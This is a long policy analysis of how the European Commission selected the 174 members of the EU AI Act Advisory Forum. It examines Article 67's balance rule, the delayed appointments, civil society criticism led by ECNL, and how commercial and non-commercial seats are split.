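# How the members of the EU AI Act Advisory Forum were chosen

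## What the AI Act requires and what the 2025 call asked for

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It bans certain uses of AI, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that implements the Act at EU level. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, coordinates how the authorities apply the law.

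Companies, civil society organisations and academics sit on the Advisory Forum and advise the Commission and the Board. The Commission chose the 174 members from more than 700 applications, according to its *AI Advisory Forum* page. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describes the Forum as the only formal body in which civil society has a mandated role in guiding how the Act works in practice. ECNL has a staff member on the Forum and therefore some interest in its standing. If that description is right, though, NGOs that are outnumbered on the Forum have no other formal seat from which to make up the difference.

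### What Article 67 provides

The Forum's legal basis is Article 67 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 67* page reproduces in full. Under the article's first paragraph, the Forum provides technical expertise, advises the Board and the Commission, and contributes to their work under the Act. Neither the Board nor the Commission has to follow the Forum's recommendations, and Article 67 does not require them to explain why they did not follow one.

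Paragraph 8 narrows the role further. The Forum may prepare opinions, recommendations and other written advice "at the request of the Board or the Commission". It has no express right to issue a formal opinion on its own initiative, even on a subject such as draft guidelines for high-risk systems, and it cannot make either body request one. Members can raise what they like in meetings, and paragraph 9 lets them set up standing or temporary sub-groups to look into specific questions. The general task of advising in paragraph 1 could be read to allow unsolicited advice. The text does not rule that out, although paragraph 8 would then add very little.

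Standardisation is the exception, because the Commission must consult the Forum, among other stakeholders, when it prepares standardisation requests and drafts common specifications under Articles 40 and 41, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). A standardisation request asks the European standards bodies to write technical standards that support the Act. A company that follows the resulting harmonised standard can presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission can set technical requirements itself, called common specifications. These standards and specifications settle much of what the Act requires from day to day, such as how a company should manage risks or test a system for accuracy, so the Forum's role here matters more than the Act's modest wording suggests, even though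 the Commission's only duty is to consult it.

Five organisations hold permanent seats by law and did not have to apply. Two are EU agencies, the Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) and the cybersecurity agency ENISA. The other three are the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC (which covers electrical engineering) and ETSI (telecommunications). The arrangement is slightly odd, because the Commission addresses its standardisation requests to these three bodies, so when it consults the Forum on a draft request, it is also consulting the organisations that will receive it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the seats reflect how heavily the Act relies on harmonised standards. That is a fair reason, and the people who will have to write a standard are well placed to say whether a request is workable.

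The Commission appoints the other members. It must choose stakeholders with "recognised expertise in the field of AI", which Article 67 does not define. The Article gives neither the European Parliament nor the member states a say in the choice. Members serve for two years. The Act allows an extension "by up to no more than four years", which is poorly drafted because it could mean four years on top of the first two or four years in total. The Commission has settled on a term that is "renewable once", which allows members to serve up to four years in total.

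In most other respects the Forum runs itself. It draws up its own rules of procedure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) dates their adoption to 16 November 2026. The Forum elects two co-chairs for two-year terms, renewable once. It must meet at least twice a year and may invite outside experts and other stakeholders. It must also write an annual report on its activities, the only document that Article 67 expressly requires to be public.

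### The balance rule

The argument about the Forum's membership is mostly about paragraph 2, which calls for "a balanced selection of stakeholders" and names industry, start-ups, SMEs, civil society and academia. (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises, in EU usage firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or balance sheet.) It also calls for balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side only, between SMEs and other undertakings. Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to appoint members in line with these criteria.

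There is no quota, and "balanced" could mean equal halves, rough parity, or only that no side is too small to be heard. Taken literally, the two sentences lead to different totals. If the Commission had divided its 174 seats equally between commercial and non-commercial interests, and then divided the commercial seats equally between SMEs and larger firms, there would be 87 non-commercial members and 43 or 44 from each type of firm. If it had instead given equal shares to the five groups in the first sentence, each would have about 35 seats, and the commercial side would hold about 104, or 60 percent, because three of the five groups are businesses. Either result could count as "balanced". A lawyer would probably give more weight to the second sentence because it is more specific, but neither sentence uses the word "equal".

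It is also unclear which members count as commercial and which as non-commercial. The rule is about interests, and an organisation's legal form is an unreliable guide to those. A trade association can be a registered non-profit and exist to represent companies, and a university laboratory can depend partly on industry grants. Article 67 does not define a commercial interest, so anyone who wants to check the balance has to classify the members first, and two honest people could reach different counts from the same list. FRA (2026) lists five permanent members alongside the 174 non-permanent ones, which makes 179 in all. The balance rule covers "the membership" as a whole, but the Commission controls only the 174, so it is unclear whether the permanent members should be counted, though five seats would hardly affect the result.

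It is harder to determine what must be balanced. "Membership" most naturally refers to seats, and the rule does not mention votes, speaking time or the drafting of opinions, which can be uneven even when seats are balanced. For example, a large firm with a public policy department can send a well-prepared person to every sub-group, which an NGO with a staff of three cannot do. The criteria also apply to the co-chairs, whom the Forum must elect in accordance with paragraph 2, but Article 67 does not expressly extend them to sub-groups or to the experts whom the Forum invites. It also does not mention observers, although the European Commission says the AI Office may invite more stakeholders to join in that role. A Forum with balanced membership could therefore do most of its work in unbalanced sub-groups without clearly breaching the rule.

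ECNL and artificialintelligenceact.eu both think the rule is meant to prevent any single category of interest from dominating the advice. That is a sensible inference, and if it is correct, counting members is only part of the test. But the wording of the rule covers only membership and the co-chairs.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, was going through the legislature during the selection but came too late to affect it. The Commission announced its appointments on 1 June, under the original text. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026 and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The balance rule also seems to have survived unchanged, since the version on ai-act-law.eu, which predates the Omnibus, matches the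 Commission's online edition of the Act word for word.

### How the Forum differs from the Scientific Panel

Article 68 creates a second advisory body, the Scientific Panel, which is easy to confuse with the Forum. The Commission recruited for both in the summer of 2025, with the same application deadline, and announced both on the same day in June 2026. The two bodies reflect different ideas of what makes advice trustworthy.

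The Panel consists of 60 individuals who deal mainly with GPAI models. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) lists two entry requirements, a PhD or equivalent experience and independence from any AI provider. Under the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), independence means that a candidate may not work for or have a contract with a company that provides an AI system or GPAI model, either when applying or at any point during the term. Candidates had to declare any jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years that related to the Panel's field, as well as current investments above a threshold and relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission promised to publish the declarations of those it selected.

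Article 67 does not require Forum members to be independent. Someone who works for an AI company cannot join the Panel but is an obvious candidate for the Forum, since the Act asks for industry by name. Forum members are chosen because they have a stake in how the Commission applies the law. The Forum therefore has to rely on balance, as the Panel relies on independence. If partisan members are supposed to correct for one another, their proportions matter far more than they would among sixty disinterested experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), which announced the appointments, blurs the distinction a little by describing the expertise of both bodies as "independent". For the Forum, the word presumably means independent of the Commission, because many members plainly are not independent of the companies that the Act regulates.

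The Panel is also better equipped than the Forum. It can alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks from GPAI models under Article 90 of the Act, while Article 67 gives the Forum no comparable power. The Commission pays Panel experts when it appoints them as rapporteurs or contributors for particular tasks. The Panel also has its own regulation, European Commission (2025), which provides for objective selection criteria and a public call. Article 67 doesn't provide for a similar regulation for the Forum. Beyond the few criteria in the Act, the Commission could largely decide what to ask of Forum applicants.

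### The call of July 2025

The call was open from 17 July to 14 September 2025. Article 67 began to apply during that period, on 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 67*. On 1 August, the European Commission acknowledged in *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025) that the Act's governance bodies had to be in place by the next day. It counted the Forum among the bodies it had "already launched", but it had only opened applications and did not appoint members until June 2026.

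Applications were open to "experts from organisations with a proven track record in AI-related fields", according to ECTP's *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025), a notice from a technology platform for the construction sector. This wording appears to exclude independent researchers, and it doesn't specify whether a seat belongs to the expert or to the employer. CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025) describes organisations as the applicants, while MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum to guide implementation* (2025) describes experts as the applicants. The difference would matter if a member changed jobs, because someone who moved from an NGO to an AI company and kept the seat would shift the forum's balance without any new appointment.

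In 2018 the Commission recruited a smaller body, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, to advise on AI policy and write ethics guidelines. The European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* of that group distinguished individuals acting in a personal capacity, individuals representing an interest that several stakeholders share, and organisations. It capped the group at 30 members and allowed a reserve list of up to 30 more. It also required everyone except individuals acting in a personal capacity to sign up to the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of organisations that lobby its institutions. The Scientific Panel call also fixed the number of seats and set up a reserve list. The notices of the Forum call from CADE, ECTP and MLex, and the summary in Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025), mention no seat number, reserve list or registration duty.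 CADE directed applicants to the application documents and terms of reference for the details.

Under the notices, members would take part in meetings and sub-groups and contribute in writing, and the Commission would not pay them. This is a small burden for a company with regulatory staff, and at some companies it is already part of somebody's job. A small NGO or start-up has to take the hours from other work. The terms were the same for everyone, but they were probably hardest to meet for the groups that the balance rule is meant to bring in.

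Set beside Article 67, the terms in these notices are partly the Act's and partly the Commission's own:

| Subject | Article 67 | The 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | "Recognised expertise in the field of AI" | Experts from organisations with a track record in AI-related fields |
| Groups | Industry, start-ups, SMEs, civil society, academia | The same five |
| Commercial and non-commercial interests | Must balance | Balance is an aim |
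| Region and gender | No mention | Balance is an aim |
| Term | Two years, extendable | Two years, renewable once |
| Pay | No mention | None |

The 2025 call's main additions to the Act's criteria are regional and gender balance. Article 68(2) of the Act requires fair representation of regions and genders on the Scientific Panel. The Act has no such requirement for the Forum, but the Commission applied the same idea there. By June 2026 the Commission also described a further aim of having a good spread of expertise, including specialists in AI literacy, general-purpose AI and the sectors the Act covers.

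These are reasonable criteria for an advisory body, but each gives the Commission another reason to prefer one applicant to another, and none of the notices ranks them. They also differ in legal weight, since Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests but not a spread of nationalities.

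## The nine months between the deadline and the appointments

The Commission named the Forum's members 260 days after applications closed on 14 September 2025. Article 67 sets no date for the appointments, but the Act's governance bodies were due to be in place on 2 August 2025. By that measure, the Forum was already overdue when applications closed and ten months late when its members were named.

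Part of the delay came before the nine months that the critics count. The minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025) show that the AI Office presented its planning for the Forum to the member states on 24 March 2025. The call opened almost four months later, sixteen days before Article 67 took effect, which was too late for any serious selection to finish by that date.

### What the Commission disclosed

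The AI Board met three times while applicants were waiting, on 24 October, 4 December and 20 March, according to the European Commission. The Forum exists partly to advise the Board, so these meetings were the obvious place for an update. A summary of the October meeting by ERTICO, a partnership for transport technology, lists the Commission's immediate priorities as preparing the AI Omnibus, promoting a help desk for companies and launching a code of practice on AI-generated content. The Forum is not on that list. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), the public account of the March meeting, does not mention the Forum, though the unspecified "other updates" on implementation it refers to could have included the selection.

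The Commission does not seem to have given a public reason for the delay. It announced the new members on 1 June without mentioning how long the selection had taken. The most likely explanation is the number of applications, since officials had to weigh more than 700 against several criteria. That could easily take several months, but the AI Office could still have published a provisional date.

Slow administration seems a better explanation for the delay than an attempt to keep civil society out. The Scientific Panel's sixty technical experts, who had the same deadline, also had to wait until 1 June, and the Commission would have had little reason to delay them if it were trying to exclude civil society. One selection may also have held up the other.

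### The open letter of April 2026

On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office. ECNL coordinated the letter, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The signatories listed in ECNL (2026) include Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC, the public service union federation EPSU, several disability groups and the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin.

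The applicants said that several of them had asked the AI Office for a timeline and an explanation of the remaining steps, but had not received "sufficient information". Seven months after the deadline, they still did not know the result or the date of a first meeting.

The signatories said that discussions about prohibited practices, the classification of high-risk systems and fundamental rights obligations were meanwhile taking place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board. Outsiders need contacts, knowledge of the institutions and, preferably, an office in Brussels to influence such discussions. The signatories argued that this shuts out many civil society groups, especially those that work with the communities most exposed to harm from AI.

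The Commission's own documents partly support this. In its proposal for the AI Omnibus, the Commission reports that its services held "a large number of bilateral meetings" with stakeholders in 2025. Organisations that know whom to ask get most of these meetings. Some of the signatories, including BEUC, are well established in Brussels and were not the worst affected, and on this point they were speaking for smaller groups.

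The signatories' argument about money is more practical. Many civil society organisations and academic researchers have uncertain funding, so they need to know in advance when work will begin to raise money for it and keep staff available. A company can usually cope with a nine-month delay, but an NGO that had set aside part of someone's time for the autumn of 2025 may have lost the grant, or the person, by the following June. The signatories gave no examples, but the delay could cause this harm even if the Forum's advice would have changed nothing.

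They asked the AI Office to prioritise the Forum and to publish a timeline and process. They also asked for practical measures to help civil society take part in implementing and enforcing the Act, inside and outside the Forum. They cited the EU's recently adopted Civil Society Strategy, which commits the Commission to predictable, transparent and inclusive engagement. None of the requests concerned how many seats civil society should have.

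There is no known public reply from the AI Office. ECNL's July account of the episode mentions the letter and the creation of the Forum in June, but no reply. The appointments came 33 days after the letter. The selection was so large that it was probably almost finished by the end of April, so the letter at most sped up the last steps.

### The "Reality Checks" on the AI Omnibus

The signatories of the letter mentioned changes to the Act only briefly, writing that the Forum could have advised on them and on the implementation schedule. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, addressed the changes more sharply in a statement published the same day. According to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission had limited discussion of the AI Omnibus to "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry, without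 robustly consulting civil society. ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) makes the same complaint in the same words.

In a reality check, the Commission asks a focus group how a law works in practice. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, these sessions ran from 15 September to 6 October 2025, so they began the day after the Forum's call closed. The document reports that businesses and representatives of civil society met to discuss everyday problems with implementation and to estimate compliance costs.

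The two accounts are compatible, since a session with ten companies and one NGO would fit both and EDRi gives no figures. The purpose probably favoured industry, because companies bear most compliance costs and are best able to estimate them. The same staff document lists the participants in a different kind of meeting, a dialogue on data policy that Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen held on 1 July 2025. The list has 23 entries, and BEUC is the only consumer or rights organisation. Most of the others are companies, such as BMW, Lufthansa and Mistral AI, or business associations. That meeting was about data law, so the list is not direct evidence of who attended the AI sessions, but it makes EDRi's description easier to believe.

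However, EDRi is wrong that discussion was *limited* to the reality checks. The Commission held an open call for evidence on the wider digital package from 16 September to 14 October 2025. It drew 512 responses according to the staff document, or 513 according to the proposal, including some from civil society groups, academics and private citizens. A separate panel of SMEs produced 106 written responses. After the Commission published the proposal, BEUC replied in detail to a further consultation with *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (5 February 2026).

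Other advisory bodies also considered the text. The European Data Protection Board was due to adopt a joint opinion on it with the EU's data protection supervisor on 20 January, according to the agenda in EDPB (2026). The European Economic and Social Committee, a long-standing EU body of employers, trade unions and other civil society organisations, took up its own opinion on 18 March (EESC, 2026). The Omnibus was new legislation, for which civil society has older channels such as the Committee, though the Forum may well be civil society's only formal seat in *implementing* the AI Act, as ECNL maintains.

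A written submission is still a poor substitute for a forum. An NGO that answers a call for evidence does not hear what a software company has told the Commission, and the company never has to respond to the NGO. The letter's signatories made this point when they described the Forum as a shared dialogue that helps each side understand the other's position. They also welcomed the AI Office's ad hoc consultations with public interest groups. The Office was therefore talking to these groups, but it chose when and on what terms.

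### Whether the delay made a difference

In July, ECNL pointed out that the guidelines on prohibited practices, the guidelines on high-risk systems and the AI Omnibus had gone ahead without structured input from stakeholders. The same was true of the code of practice on AI-generated content and the early work on new technical standards. The Act requires the Commission to consult the Forum on only one of these five processes.

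| Work | Dates | Did the Commission have to consult the Forum? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Omnibus | Proposal 19 November 2025; Council position 13 March 2026; first three-way negotiation 26 March 2026 | No |
| Guidelines on high-risk classification | In preparation in November 2025; legal deadline 2 February 2026 | No, only the AI Board |
| Code of practice on AI-generated content | Under way in September 2025; second draft by 20 March 2026 | No |
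| New standardisation requests | Preparatory report by an AI Board sub-group, probably endorsed 20 March 2026 | Yes, when it prepares a request |
| Guidelines on prohibited practices | First published February 2025 | No |

In the last row, ECNL is mistaken, or at least imprecise. The Commission published the guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, more than five months before it invited anyone to apply to the Forum, and the AI Office went over them with the Board that March. A Forum appointed on time would still have come too late for them. The April letter is more accurate because it refers to continuing *discussions* about the prohibitions, and questions about how to apply a ban continue after the first guidelines on it are published.

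The high-risk guidelines are a better example. They help companies work out whether their systems fall under the Act's strictest requirements, and a hospital, a software supplier and a disability group could be expected to have different and useful views on that question. Article 6 requires the Commission to consult the AI Board before issuing the guidelines but does not mention the Forum, so the Forum's advice would have been optional. It could still have been valuable, and it could have come in time, since work on the guidelines continued through the months in which the Forum should have existed.

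They were also only one part of a long programme of guidance. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 lists twelve sets that were being prepared, including a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Where that work continued after June 2026, the Commission could still ask the Forum for advice, so the members may have missed only the chance to advise on the early drafts because of the delay.

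The Forum's late appointment seems to have done little harm to the code of practice on AI-generated content, because the drafting was already so open that the Forum would probably have added little. The European Commission's *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency* (2025) shows that the AI Office was already writing to member states about a Board sub-group on the subject on 24 September 2025. By March the drafters had incorporated written comments from hundreds of participants and observers, including civil society. The Commission and the Board did not approve the finished code until 9 July, five weeks after the appointments.

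Standards are the one area where the law entitles the Forum to be consulted. The Commission appears to have made no new standardisation request in these months, so it probably did not breach its duty to consult. But the groundwork went ahead. A Board sub-group asked national delegations which further standards they wanted in the next twelve months. Before answering, each delegation was to consult authorities, industry, researchers and, "where appropriate, civil society". The survey seems to have led to one of three reports that the Board endorsed on 20 March. The Forum can still comment on any request that follows, but governments drew up the list of standards without it.

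The remaining item, the Omnibus, is the most important and the hardest to judge. The Commission's proposals included tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, and dropping the duty to register certain systems that their providers consider exempt. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) disputes this and describes the changes as substantive. *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, traces many of them to the demands of large technology companies. Whoever is right, outside advice would have been especially useful because there was no full impact assessment. The Forum would also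 have brought rights groups together with the European standards bodies, whose unfinished work was one of the Commission's main reasons for postponing the rules.

The dates weaken the case somewhat. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November, only 66 days after the Forum's call closed, so even a quick selection would probably not have produced a working body in time to advise on the draft. The text then went to the Parliament and the Council, and Article 67 does not make the Forum an adviser to either. The Forum could have advised the Commission, which took part in the negotiations, or the member states through the Board, but only if one of them had asked. It still had no members on 26 March, when, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026), the three institutions held their first negotiating session.

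For the Omnibus, the late opening of the call in the summer of 2025 probably mattered more than the slow selection that followed. If the Commission had opened the call soon after it presented its plans to the Board in March 2025, the Forum could have been meeting by September, when officials were gathering evidence for the proposal.

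## Who was appointed and how far the membership is balanced

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 174 members from more than 700 applications, so at most about one applicant in four got a seat. In its press release, the Commission named the groups that the members come from and said that it had also aimed for gender balance, geographical balance and a good spread of expertise. It gave no figures for any of these and did not mention the balance between commercial and non-commercial interests that Article 67 requires. The omission may just be loose drafting, since the July 2025 call had included that balance, according to CADE.

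The Commission directs readers looking for the members' names to its Register of expert groups, a public database of its advisory bodies. Neither the press release nor the Commission's page on the Forum gives totals for large companies, SMEs, business associations, NGOs or universities, or by country. The only published total for any part of the membership seems to be ECNL's count of non-profit organisations, and most of the argument about balance relies on that count.

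### The known members

Many of the names in circulation come from a report on the Czech news site Lupa.cz by Brejlová, in *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*, which covers the largest companies and industry associations. Most of the others come from the organisations' own announcements. Together they identify 31 of the 174 appointed members:

| Group | Members named so far |
|---|---|
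| AI developers | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Other companies | Bosch, EcoVadis, IBM, Philips, Qualcomm, Starkdata |
| Business associations | ACEA (carmakers), BDI (German industry), DigitalEurope (digital technology), Eurosmart (digital security), the European AI Forum, and the Czech, German and Lithuanian AI associations |
| Civil society | ALLAI, CDT Europe, ECNL, ERGO Network, Open Future |
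| Universities and research institutes | CZS Institute for AI and Law (Tübingen), Kempelen Institute (Slovakia), Luleå University of Technology, Politecnico di Milano, Tecnalia |

Companies and their associations account for 21 of these 31, but that share is a poor guide to the whole membership. Journalists pick out famous names, and organisations with press offices are more likely to announce their seats.

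Of the seven AI developers, only Mistral AI has its headquarters in the EU. Including developers based elsewhere is reasonable because the Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Canada's National Research Council attends as an observer, according to Brejlová.

Brejlová also reports that Czechia has a single member, Lukáš Benzl, who chairs the country's AI association. An even split of the 174 seats among the 27 member states would give each six or seven, so one seems low for a country of more than ten million people. But many members are European networks or foreign companies that belong to no particular member state, and nobody outside the Commission knows how many Czechs applied. Benzl has taken on a lot for one unpaid representative, since he says he wants to bring in the experience of Czech companies, start-ups, public authorities,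 schools and research institutes.

### Who sits in the seats

The notices of the 2025 call did not make clear whether a seat would belong to a person or an organisation, but the Commission seems to have allowed both. Luleå University of Technology (2026) describes its robotics professor George Nikolakopoulos as "an individual expert member". The University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026) names the institute as the member and Kristof Meding as its representative. Open Future (2026) likewise calls Zuzanna Warso its representative. The distinction can be unclear in practice, because Luleå also presents Nikolakopoulos's appointment as the university's own.

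Luleå reports that the Commission assessed applicants on their expertise, professional achievements, leadership experience and capacity to contribute. These criteria suit a professor with many publications, but it is harder to see how officials would apply them to a trade association or a network of Roma organisations. None of the criteria concerns balance, so the Commission must have weighed that separately, but it has not explained how.

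An association can also give its seat to someone who works for a company in its industry. Eurosmart chose Stéphane Gentric, chief AI scientist at IDEMIA, which makes biometric identification technology, a field that the Act regulates closely. Robert Kilian, who represents the German AI association, is on its board and is also chief legal officer of Noxtua, which sells AI for legal work, according to KI Bundesverband (2026). Such appointments are not improper, since associations often have few specialists of their own. Eurosmart also says that a task force of interested members will coordinate its contributions, so Gentric should be speaking for more than IDEMIA. Still, IDEMIA gets a close view of the Forum's discussions without having its own seat.

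Some interests have several seats. The European AI Forum, an umbrella body for national AI associations, has a seat, and so do three of its members, the Czech, German and Lithuanian associations, according to its *EAIF newsletter* (2026). DigitalEurope's members include large technology companies, some of which presumably have their own seats. Civil society networks could overlap in the same way. But ERGO Network's *Roma voices enter EU AI governance* (2026) describes the network as the only Roma organisation on the Advisory Forum, so the Roma community has one seat, held by the network's communications manager.

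Some institutions have people on both of the Act's advisory bodies. Tübingen has Michèle Finck on the Scientific Panel and its institute on the Forum. TECNALIA (2026), a Spanish research centre, has Javier del Ser on the Panel and Erkuden Ríos on the Forum. The same institution can therefore supply a disinterested expert to the Panel and a stakeholder to the Forum, which makes academics the hardest group to classify by interest.

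### ECNL's count of 36

On 7 July, five weeks after the appointments, ECNL reported that 36 of the 174 members (20.7 percent) represent organisations registered as non-profit. It wrote that "only a fifth of the seats" go to groups focused on advancing rights and the public interest in AI governance.

The second statement does not follow from the first, because business associations can be non-profits too. The German AI association, for example, represents more than 650 companies but is an *eingetragener Verein*, a form that German law reserves for associations whose main purpose is not to run a business of their own. ECNL does not list the 36 organisations, so it is unclear whether it counted associations like this one. If it did, rights and public-interest groups have fewer than 36 seats and are less well represented than ECNL suggests.

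Some research institutes are foundations or associations, so they could be among the 36 even though they do not campaign for anything. Public universities probably are not, and neither are professors whom the Commission appointed as individuals, even if they study discrimination or fundamental rights. The number of members who would usually side with rights groups could therefore be higher or lower than 36. Checking this would require the full member list.

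ECNL has an interest in whether the membership is seen as balanced, because it coordinates the human rights organisations that deal with the Forum and wants them to have more influence there. It also appears to be the main public critic of the Forum's membership. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, by contrast, largely follows the Commission's announcement.

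Corporate Europe Observatory has made a similar complaint about JTC 21, the committee in which CEN and CENELEC develop the EU's AI standards. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an unsigned summary of the group's 2025 report, 55 percent of the committee's 143 members represented corporate or consultancy interests, while 23 members (16 percent) came from academia and 13 (9 percent) from civil society. The group blamed high fees, limited transparency and the cost of taking part, and noted that the organisations that EU law recognises as representing societal interests have no vote. Civil society seems to have done better on the Forum, as it should given that Article 67 requires a balanced membership. It has up to a fifth of the seats there, though the two counts use different categories. NGOs have little chance of shaping standards in JTC 21, so their Forum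 seats matter as a way to comment on the requests for those standards.

### Commercial and non-commercial seats

An equal split between commercial and non-commercial interests would give each side 87 seats. If all 36 non-profits are non-commercial, another 51 non-commercial members would have to come from the remaining 138, and most of those 51 would have to be academics. Each business association among the 36 non-profits would add one to the 51 needed.

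It is not known whether academics hold about 50 seats on the Forum. They could, because Europe has many universities and research institutes that are used to applying to the Commission. But 50 seats would be well above an equal share for one of the five groups that Article 67 names. If academics hold closer to 35, the non-commercial side has around 70 seats, or 40 percent.

That second result would match the reading of the rule that gives each of the five groups about 35 seats, almost exactly the 36 that ECNL counted for civil society. ECNL names only four groups (civil society, academia, start-ups and industry). An equal division among those would give civil society 43 or 44 seats, seven or eight more than ECNL counted. Whether civil society's share looks fair therefore depends on whether the seats are divided among four groups or five.

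The figure does not show that the Commission broke the law. To show that, a critic would have to classify the other 138 members and persuade a court that "balanced" means close to equal. The Commission could answer that academics are non-commercial, and it would probably be right in law.

I think ECNL's argument is stronger on substance than on law. A professor who builds robots may have no commercial interest in the Act but still view its requirements much as a developer would. Counting that professor as a non-commercial member satisfies the rule without giving a disability group or a consumer organisation any more support. Even with parity between commercial and non-commercial members, rights groups could be a small minority on the Forum, and they will need allies among the academics or the companies to win any vote.

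### SMEs and larger companies

The second part of the rule requires a balance between SMEs and other undertakings within the commercial category. ECNL does not discuss this balance, and nobody has published a count of the SMEs on the Forum. The companies known to be members don't show whether the balance was achieved, because the press has mostly named the biggest ones.

Even with the full list, counting members by category would be awkward. The rule's first sentence mentions start-ups, but its second distinguishes only between SMEs and other businesses, so a start-up that has grown beyond 250 employees belongs in the same category as Google. The EU's definition of an SME also considers who owns a company, so a firm with twenty staff that belongs to a large group usually does not qualify as an SME.

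Business associations, which make up eight of the 31 known members, are a bigger problem because an association is not obviously an SME or a larger undertaking. One could leave associations out of the count or classify each by its members, but membership can be misleading. In a reply to Corporate Europe Observatory that did not concern the Forum, DigitalEurope (2026) rejected the description of itself as a mainly Big Tech lobby and wrote that large technology firms are "a small part of a broad membership base" that includes 43 national associations. That may well be accurate as a count of members, but whose interests the association advances also depends on who pays the fees and who has the staff to sit on its committees.

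This part of the rule matters only if small firms want something different from large ones. The European AI Forum, which says its members represent more than 3,000 companies, start-ups, research institutions and experts, is a useful test. In June it called for an emergency summit on Europe's dependence on foreign AI, after a US directive restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. It wants public authorities to favour European AI and cloud services when they buy technology. That would presumably take business from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which also sit on the Advisory Forum.

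The association, though, wants the EU to confirm that existing copyright exceptions for text and data mining cover the whole process of training a model. Large developers would probably welcome that as much as small ones. They are likely to agree on many questions under the AI Act too, since nearly every company wants compliance to be cheaper and more predictable. Small firms have a good claim to separate seats because they have fewer lawyers and feel the costs sooner, but NGOs probably can't count on them to vote against the large companies very often.

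### The case for the Commission's selection

The best argument for having many companies on the Forum is that they have to apply the law and know things about it that others don't. A company that runs an AI system can tell the Commission whether a proposed test is feasible, how long it takes and what it costs. Kilian makes this argument on behalf of the KI Bundesverband, saying that technical standards turn the law into practical requirements, which companies must be able to implement quickly and at reasonable cost. Benzl likewise wants regulation to support innovation and competitiveness as well as safety and trust.

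This argument is strong for standards, the one area where the Forum has a guaranteed role, and weaker elsewhere. A supplier of recruitment software knows how its product ranks candidates, but it may know much less about how a rejected candidate could discover that the ranking was unfair. ERGO Network argues for including affected communities because, if only those who build, sell or use AI systems shape the rules, regulators may miss some of the most serious harms or treat them as technical problems. Neither argument determines how many seats each group should have, but together they support the mixture that Article 67 requires.

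EcoVadis (2026), which rates the sustainability of companies' supply chains, announced that its seat gives it "a direct voice" in turning the Act's text into technical design requirements. This exaggerates the role of a purely advisory body, but a company that sees membership this way will probably work hard at it, which makes the balance of the membership more important.

Another defence of the business membership is its variety. The Act affects cars, medical technology, identity checks, recruitment and many other fields, and a handful of companies could not cover them all. The Commission said it wanted specialists in different sectors, and ACEA, Philips and Eurosmart do have different expertise. But each additional sector tends to bring in another company or trade association, while one digital rights group may have to follow every sector.

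The Commission could also choose only from those who applied, and it does not seem to have published how many applications came from each group. If non-profits won their 36 seats at the average success rate, they submitted about 145 applications. If they submitted fewer, the Commission favoured them, and if they submitted many more, they fared worse than other applicants. The lack of pay may well have discouraged small NGOs from applying.

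A shortage of non-profit applicants would explain the result but only partly excuse it. Article 67 sets no size for the Forum, so the Commission could have improved the balance by appointing fewer companies, though this would have left some sectors out. Whether it faced that choice depends on how many qualified NGOs and academics it turned down, which it could clarify by publishing the number of applicants and appointments in each group.

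## The first meetings, the co-chairs and the rules of procedure

An advisory body with an uneven membership can still give balanced advice if the minority has a say over the agenda, sits in the sub-groups that write the drafts and can record its disagreement in writing. If the larger side controls all of these, it has more influence than its seats alone would give it. The Forum had not yet decided most of these matters when it first met.

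### The first meeting and ECNL's questions

The Commission hosted the inaugural session on 19 June 2026, 18 days after it announced the members. FRA had announced the session as an online meeting. ECNL wrote on 7 July that the Forum still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure. Members settled both on 16 November, 150 days after the first session. According to the Commission, the AI Office and the national authorities were due to start enforcing the Act on 2 August, so the Forum had no elected co-chairs during the first months of enforcement.

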